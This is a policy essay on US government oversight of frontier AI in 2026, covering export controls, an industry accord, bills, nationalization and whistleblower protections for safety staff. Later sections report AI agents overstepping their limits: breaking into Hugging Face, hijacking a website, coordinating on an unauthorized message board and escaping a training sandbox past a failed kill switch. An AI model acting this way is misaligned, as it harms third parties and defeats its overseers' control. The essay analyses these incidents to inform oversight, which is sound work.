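In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on such models, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier version had allowed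 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also rules out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its public version. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

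On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said the process should not become "the long-term default." The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

Critics with different politics called this licensing in practice. They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favors rapid technological progress and made the point in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security, a legal journal, had pointed out that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress. The Commerce Department got much the same result by using its existing export control powers.

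Fear of hacking was probably a real motive for withdrawing Fable, since the government also held back GPT-5.6, whose developer had just agreed to work with the military. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly on Mythos. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials withdrew Fable mainly to punish Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon, and that may have played a part.

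Outsiders can't easily tell how much control the government still has over model releases, because the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. A month later, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered.

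According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies would have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the government's review. Safety researchers, if included, may be unable to test the model further while officials are deciding what to do with it.

The government's review may also miss what those researchers worry about most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to protection against cyberattacks. An official checking a model for hacking ability might not notice that it deceives its developers.

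### The accord and the task force

By September, government officials had another reason to step in. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters then reported that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps," as Irwin recounts in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). A private company can evidently hide an accident even without classification rules.

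On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

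On October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The report is therefore due in February 2027. The task force has told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

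The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on December 3. The companies agreed that by December 31 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce plans for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

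All of this is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that choose them. Contractors' ratings of their own workplaces at the weapons plants had a similar weakness.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

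Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would do the testing under both bills.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI is advancing.

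These bills would not make the government an owner or builder of AI, so the regulator, unlike the AEC, would have no production targets of its own. The Commerce Department does promote American industry, but that is a weaker conflict of interest than the AEC's. Government evaluators inside the companies would also give worried employees an official to talk to, though the law might not protect employees who did so.

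### Who wants more state control

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would build AI at least as capable as people before China did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more detailed case that June in *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through literal nationalization. The companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture that worked with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

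His strongest argument is that China would try hard to steal a superintelligent model, which he doubts any private company could protect without the intelligence agencies. He also argues that no chief executive should command something so powerful. On safety, he fears that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a national project with a clear lead could slow down. He admits he is "not confident" that the government would handle this well.

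The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the safety argument some support, because in the model a disaster is less likely when there are fewer rivals. But merging the American companies would not end the race with China, and might intensify it.

Aschenbrenner's security plan would also make it harder for staff to object. Core researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." A researcher who thought a model was unsafe could tell fewer people about it and could not easily resign in protest.

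Part of his forecast has come true. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks on its own, to draw in the security agencies, and Mythos did roughly that. He also predicted that the companies would merge and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Neither has happened, though by his dates there is still time for both.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. At November's valuation, half of Anthropic alone would be worth about $650 billion. Senior Trump officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about government shares or a cut of the profits, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government with a large stake would lose money whenever it delayed a profitable model, which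 would give it a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a handful of rich men should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed even though he thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Their warnings are a good reason not to leave safety to the companies alone.

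Ackerman is less fair about a bill that Anthropic supports, which would let regulators block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50, but a threshold for government action does not make smaller harms legal. He also complains that the public can't see what the companies are doing. Nationalizing them would not necessarily help, since the government withheld information from Hanford's neighbors for 40 years.

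### Who opposes it

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now a member of the task force, called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. He would presumably object even more strongly to a state-run laboratory, though he was not discussing government ownership.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, rejects both outright government ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalization through shares or profit-sharing. He argues that competition among many companies shows which ideas work, while officials would choose winners for political reasons and could use their control to restrict speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His case is persuasive for ordinary products, where a bad idea mostly hurts the company that tried it, but weaker for a model that could cause a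 catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on others.

*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. Its writers, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, fear that a government race to superintelligence could lead to dangerous conflict between the superpowers. They would rather spread the research among governments, companies and universities, with more openness and international cooperation, as Nusca reports in *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI* (2025). A state project would probably alarm China more than private research does, because its military purpose would be harder to deny. But China may not find the present arrangement very reassuring either. Three days after the June order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced commercial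 models widely available to their own staff.

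## Would the law protect a safety dissenter in a government AI project?

The law would protect a safety dissenter fairly well if her work was unclassified, but poorly if it was secret. In a classified program, she could lose her security clearance, and with it her job, without any judge examining the reason. If she told a reporter what she knew, she could go to prison.

Consider an invented engineer, Ruth, who tests whether new AI models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her test plan calls for 40 hours of work on each model. One model arrives late, so her managers stop the test after ten hours, record a pass and keep the release date. Ruth believes the model may be dangerous, but she can't prove it, because nobody ran the other 30 hours. Her position depends on where she works:

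| | Private company in California | Contractor on unclassified work | Intelligence agency's classified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she may tell | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Certain managers, the agency's inspector general, any member of Congress | Managers, inspectors general and, by set steps, the intelligence committees |
| If she tells a reporter | No protection under the state's AI law | No protection under the contractor law | Possible prosecution |
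| If she loses her job | State court | Inspector general, then a jury | Review inside the executive branch |
| Who can overrule her managers | The company's directors | The agency paying for the work | The agency's head or the president |

### The "Right to Warn"

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI once kept departing staff quiet. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help.

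That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They asked the companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who warned of risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted the companies to encourage open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Their main legal complaint was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

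### California's law and its gaps

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, lets any employee of a frontier AI developer report that the company has broken the act, for instance by misleading the public about catastrophic risks. A smaller group, "covered employees," may also report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

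Ruth's job almost certainly puts her in the smaller group. To report the danger, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With only ten hours of results, she might struggle to show that. Reporting would be easier if her company is a large developer, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework requires the full test, stopping after ten hours breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

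She may take either report to a manager above her, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, tell her each month what it has done and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the release is next week, the officers and directors may not see her report until after it.

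If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, according to the statute as reproduced on FindLaw. She could also ask a court to stop the retaliation during the case. The official fine is much weaker. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the act.

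SB 53 leaves out many people who might be the first to notice a bad test. LawAI points out that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators, and that California's labor law generally excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including some contractors. Nobody knows yet how far "covered employee" extends beyond a company's safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

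The act also does little to make anyone respond to Ruth's report. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company has ignored its own framework, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. The state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change what they are doing. From 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature an anonymized annual summary of staff reports, which should give the first official evidence of whether employees use the law.

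Two of the act's exceptions matter for a nationalized project. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, the definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Ruth's company moved its work into a federal project, she could lose much of this protection even if she kept the same job.

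Other states may offer better protection. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, notes that New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks for AI companies. New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of dangers to the public, even when no law has been broken.

### The federal proposal

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would suit Ruth better than SB 53. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. The bill would also bar employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

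The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in favor of the bill, but it did not advance in committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action in the year after its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons therefore offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* reports that by mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. AI workers then still had no federal whistleblower law specific to them.

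AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to strengthen the proposal by banning agreements that discourage reports and letting courts halt retaliation early. It also wants to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. A company could reasonably object that this would let one mistaken employee publish instructions for misusing a model. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting the warning but not the release of dangerous technical details.

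### Two disputed dismissals

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, Landymore reports in *Futurism*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. She called the allegation "absolutely false." The company also said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised."

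The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show which account is true, because an executive who raises objections can also commit misconduct. SB 53 had just taken effect and probably would not have helped her, because sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under the act. She would have needed to point to a violation of some law.

The other case, which is more directly about safety work, is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, filed against the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected the safeguards he wanted for its Grok chatbot. He alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. The company did not immediately comment, and no court has yet tested his claims. SB 53 was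 not in force when he lost his job, so he is relying on older California laws against retaliation and wrongful discharge.

### Unclassified government work

Suppose Ruth's company builds the same model for the Energy Department under an unclassified contract. A federal law, passed as a pilot program in 2013 and made permanent in 2016, would protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement of the contract, or a violation of law related to it. She could go to the department's inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing there, or to a member of Congress, GAO, the officials overseeing the contract, or a manager whose job is to investigate misconduct.

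This lets her report to more people than SB 53 does, and sets a lower standard for what she must show. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a "substantial and specific danger" may still be hard to show when experts disagree so widely about AI's risks. Ruth could instead report that her managers had told the government the model passed a test they never finished. If they had knowingly billed for that test, it could be fraud, as in the pondcrete case at Rocky Flats.

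If she lost her job, the inspector general would normally have 180 days to investigate, and the head of the department another 30 to decide. If he refused to help her, or if 210 days passed without a decision, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The department could also overrule her managers at once by refusing to accept the model, but it might want to meet the release date as much as they did.

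The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues note. If she worked for the government directly, the Act would let her tell even a reporter about the danger, unless the information was classified or a statute specifically barred its release. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, won on this point at the Supreme Court in 2015, nine years after his agency fired him. He had told a reporter that the government planned to cut protection on overnight flights during a hijacking alert.

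### Classified work

The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several other intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude any unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Ruth's rights in a secret project would depend on which agency the government put it in. As an Energy Department employee, she would keep the act's protection and could take classified facts to the department's inspector general. At the NSA she would have to use a weaker system, as would the NSA staff who run the classified hacking test under President Trump's June order. The contractor law has a similar exception for intelligence work.

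A 1998 law gives intelligence staff and contractors a way to report problems to Congress. Ruth would file an "urgent concern" with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven more days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can contact the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency's head and follow his instructions for contacting them securely.

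An urgent concern must involve a serious problem, abuse or violation in an intelligence activity, and the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters." Ruth's managers could argue that how much testing to do is a matter of opinion, or that building a general-purpose model isn't an intelligence activity.

The procedure also depends on officials who answer to the president. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress. The committees learned of it because Atkinson told them it existed. Trump dismissed him the following April. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 more inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but did not reinstate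 them.

Since 2014 the law has also banned retaliation against intelligence employees who use approved channels, and Congress extended this to contractors in 2018. Ruth would first ask her own agency to review her case. She could then appeal to a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. She generally can't take the retaliation claim to court.

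#### The clearance problem

Managers may not need to fire a troublesome employee if the agency takes away her security clearance. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base in Washington State that refitted Trident missile submarines. The Navy denied him the clearance his job required, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then removed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

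In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The board could consider only narrower questions, such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures. The majority reasoned that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgment for the agencies that hold them.

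The Egan ruling affects whistleblowers, though Egan himself was not one. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied it to a State Department employee who said the department had suspended his clearance to punish him for whistleblowing. Congress has since banned retaliatory clearance decisions, but it left their review mostly inside the executive branch.

If the government ran the only leading project, losing her clearance could end Ruth's career in frontier AI. She could not work anywhere in a centralized classified program, whereas an engineer who leaves a private company can join a competitor. Secrecy rules would also limit what she could tell other employers about her experience.

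#### Telling the public

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. Courts have not accepted the defense that a disclosure served the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, gave a news site one classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems and received a 63-month prison sentence in 2018.

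Using the approved channels first does not give an employee permission to go to the press later. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, raised concerns about a wasteful surveillance program with his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators. He later talked to a reporter, though he said he had shared nothing classified. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career.

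The government has a real interest in these penalties, because if Ruth published everything she knew about the model's weapons skills, she might help the people she was worried about. But the law makes no clear exception for a narrow warning, such as telling a reporter only that the project had skipped 30 hours of a safety test, if that fact is classified.

### The nuclear-worker law

Congress has already written a whistleblower law for dangerous technical work. It added protections for nuclear workers to the Energy Reorganization Act in 1978 and extended them to workers at weapons contractors in 1992. Tamosaitis used the law in his case over Hanford's waste plant. The law protects workers even if they complain only to their own managers, and it also protects those who refuse to take part in a practice that violates nuclear safety law.

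A worker files her complaint with the Labor Department, which is not responsible for producing plutonium. If the department has not made a final decision within a year, she can take the case to federal court. The employer faces the same burden of proof as under SB 53.

The most useful feature for Ruth would be an investigator with no stake in the release date. But the nuclear law works partly because nuclear plants have detailed safety rules that a worker can accuse them of breaking. The federal government has no comparable rules for frontier AI, so an AI version of the law would need either binding test requirements or the broader danger standard in Grassley's bill.

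The nuclear law also shows how easily Congress can leave out a secret program. It exempts contractors in the Navy's reactor program, which had a good safety record but relied on its own inspectors. The law also leaves *Egan* in place, so a government AI project could have an excellent anti-retaliation law and still remove people by taking away their clearances.

### A dissent channel inside the project

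Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralized government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should centralize AI development. She recommends a channel that has to resolve technical disputes as well as record them, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection. In the AI project, Ruth could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for her, and she could appeal if she thought the panel had not dealt with her concern. Contractors could use the process too.

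She also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. One designated person would carry out Ruth's request and stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate him. Ruth might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and an oversight board would make the final decision.

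For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. Within a year of its introduction, such messages were arriving in under an hour on average, compared with about nine and a half hours before.

The board would have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations. Before each major step, such as first using a new model inside the project, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe. The project could not go ahead unless a supermajority of the board approved. This would help Ruth more than any whistleblower law, because her managers would have to explain why ten hours of testing were enough, and she would no longer have to prove that the model was dangerous.

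#### Secrecy

Anonymity would be hard to keep in a small classified team. If only four people knew that the test had stopped early, the managers would know from the panel's first questions that one of the four had complained. The panel would also need the test results, and if managers controlled access to them under need-to-know rules, they could delay the review or choose who conducted it. Congress could prevent this by giving panel members automatic access.

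It is also uncertain whether the law would protect someone who used such a channel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, calls the question "untested." She suggests writing dissent channels into the Whistleblower Protection Act. She would also consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would cover Ruth even though she doesn't know what the missing 30 hours would have shown.

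#### Deadlines

Managers under pressure to finish quickly would probably still tolerate a short pause, and they would have less reason to punish the person who asked for it. Stopping a 100-day training run for an hour adds about 0.04% to the schedule, while stopping for a week adds 7%. The decision would be harder if Ruth asked for a week and senior officials had to weigh her doubts against a report that a rival was close behind.

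Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the power to pause to sabotage the project. Her alternative is to let staff request a pause and require the audit or risk team to review the request quickly. This would reduce the risk of sabotage, but it would take the decision away from the person who saw the problem. Immediate pauses seem better, as long as they are short and the project records who used them and why.

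The board could resist a deadline only if its members were independent and its seats were full. The nuclear Safety Board lost its quorum in 2025, and the weapons plants kept running. But vacancies could stall an AI project that needed the board's vote to proceed, so the president would have a reason to fill them. He might choose members who would approve everything, or ask Congress to suspend the voting requirement during an emergency.

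Congress would have to create such a board by law, and a president might start the project before Congress acted. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take control of the companies' computing power, though lawyers disagree about how much the act allows. A board set up later would face managers who already had a schedule and staff who had learned whether it was safe to object.

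Security clearances would need a separate fix. In *Egan* the Court left room for Congress to provide for outside review of clearance decisions. Congress could let a court order the agency to pay Ruth lost wages and damages for a retaliatory decision, while leaving the agency to decide whether she regains access to secrets.

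## Do the plutonium lessons carry over to AI?

Many of the lessons carry over. AI companies already race one another and largely police their own safety, as the plutonium plants did. A nationalized project would end the race between American companies, but it would probably add classification and security clearances. These can keep warnings secret and give managers a way to remove the people who raise them.

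| Cause of harm at the plutonium plants | AI companies in 2026 | A nationalized AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines set by a feared rival | Yes, from one another and China | Yes, from China |
| One body both producing and policing | Largely | Yes, unless Congress creates a separate regulator |
| Need-to-know rules | Trade secrets | Classification, with prison for leaks |
| Costs falling on people with no voice | Partly, though some victims can investigate and speak | More so, if the project is secret |
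| Clearances that can be withdrawn | A company can fire people, but rivals can hire them | Yes, with no rival to hire them |

### Fear of a rival

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the atomic bomb for its makers' reasons for carrying on, and found that one was that the enemy would build it anyway. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but they thought Britain needed one in case Germany had one. Tallarita finds today's arguments for building superintelligent AI "eerily similar."

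The companies also fear each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma because they would all be better off slowing down together, but none wants to slow down alone. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

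OpenAI has paused some of its work despite competition. In July, it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model that failed in ways its tests had missed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week pause in some training in August. It also adopted a rule that staff must halt a run if they can't dismiss a safety alert as false within 30 minutes, according to the same article.

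A third pause began on September 20, after a research model got out of its restricted training environment. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until October 1. The company now trains them without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

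OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defenses. It published the kinds of weaknesses they found, including new paths to the internet, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The plutonium plants seldom published anything this frank about themselves, though the Los Alamos report on Cecil Kelley's death comes close.

These pauses show that a company can stop work and delay a product while its rivals carry on. But each followed a failure, and none lasted long. Anthropic did not join the August pause, saying that its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping altogether.

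A government project could pause without losing customers to another American company, but it would still have to worry about China. The pressure to hurry might last longer than it did at Hanford, where cooling the fuel for more time hardly slowed production once plutonium was arriving steadily. In AI, the newest model matters much more than the number already built. A developer that adds ten weeks of testing to every model stays ten weeks behind where it could have been, so its managers would always have a reason to shorten the tests.

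### Producing and policing

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' hacking ability. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using such a board and decided that the test could continue. No classification rule barred the internal team and the staff who investigated the alert from sharing what they had found.

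The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a concerned customer. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By comparison, Hanford's neighbors waited 36 years to hear about the Green Run. But Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long.

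The company did worse over the German website that its agents hijacked in May. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had.

#### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the July breach, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and used AI to help read records of the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

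OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions the investigation covered, and it could redact anything confidential. METR says no redaction removed information important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about editing and redaction.

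*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to its limits, and one called for the kind of access that federal investigators get after an air crash. Others noted that OpenAI had invited the researchers back twice when the first data proved incomplete.

William Penney's inquiry into the Windscale fire also had good access, but the British government published an edited version of its report and kept the full papers secret for 30 years. METR published 91 pages less than seven weeks after the attack peaked. METR had no legal right to its access, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which does have one, reported eight refusals in the first half of 2026. A legal right isn't enough if an agency ignores it, but a company can withdraw voluntary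 access at any time. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Other authorities can at least try to force the companies to answer. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, as Alabama's had in August, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. A nationalized project might avoid most of this scrutiny, because the commission polices businesses and a state can regulate federal activities only where Congress allows it. Washington State can enforce cleanup deadlines at Hanford because Congress put federal sites under the hazardous waste law, but no similar law covers AI.

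### Secrecy and dismissal

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

Korbak said the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for her job and could not get the IT staff to disconnect it. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with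 an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI had some reason to worry about security. The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). But the researchers say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right.

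The firings could discourage other staff from talking to outside experts even if OpenAI's account is true, because the company has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. In a post Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

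In a classified project, managers could explain even less. They could also use need-to-know rules to keep an employee from seeing the test results that worried her, without firing her.

### People outside the project

Farmers near Hanford could not taste the radioactive iodine in their milk, and villagers along the Techa had no instruments to test the river. Hugging Face, by contrast, had records of what happened on its own servers. It published a detailed account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI published one, and Forlini found Hugging Face's account more technical.

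Many victims of AI accidents will be less capable. Around the start of October, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organizations to misbehavior by its agents, including an incident in which the agents targeted the Australian government. Some of these organizations may not have known about the misbehavior until OpenAI alerted them. If a secret government project caused a similar breach, officials could classify it and leave the victims to guess who had attacked them.

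### The case that nationalization would help

AI companies have a financial reason to dislike warnings. A researcher who says her company's next model is dangerous could lower the value of her own shares and her colleagues'. A government laboratory would have no share price or product launch to protect.

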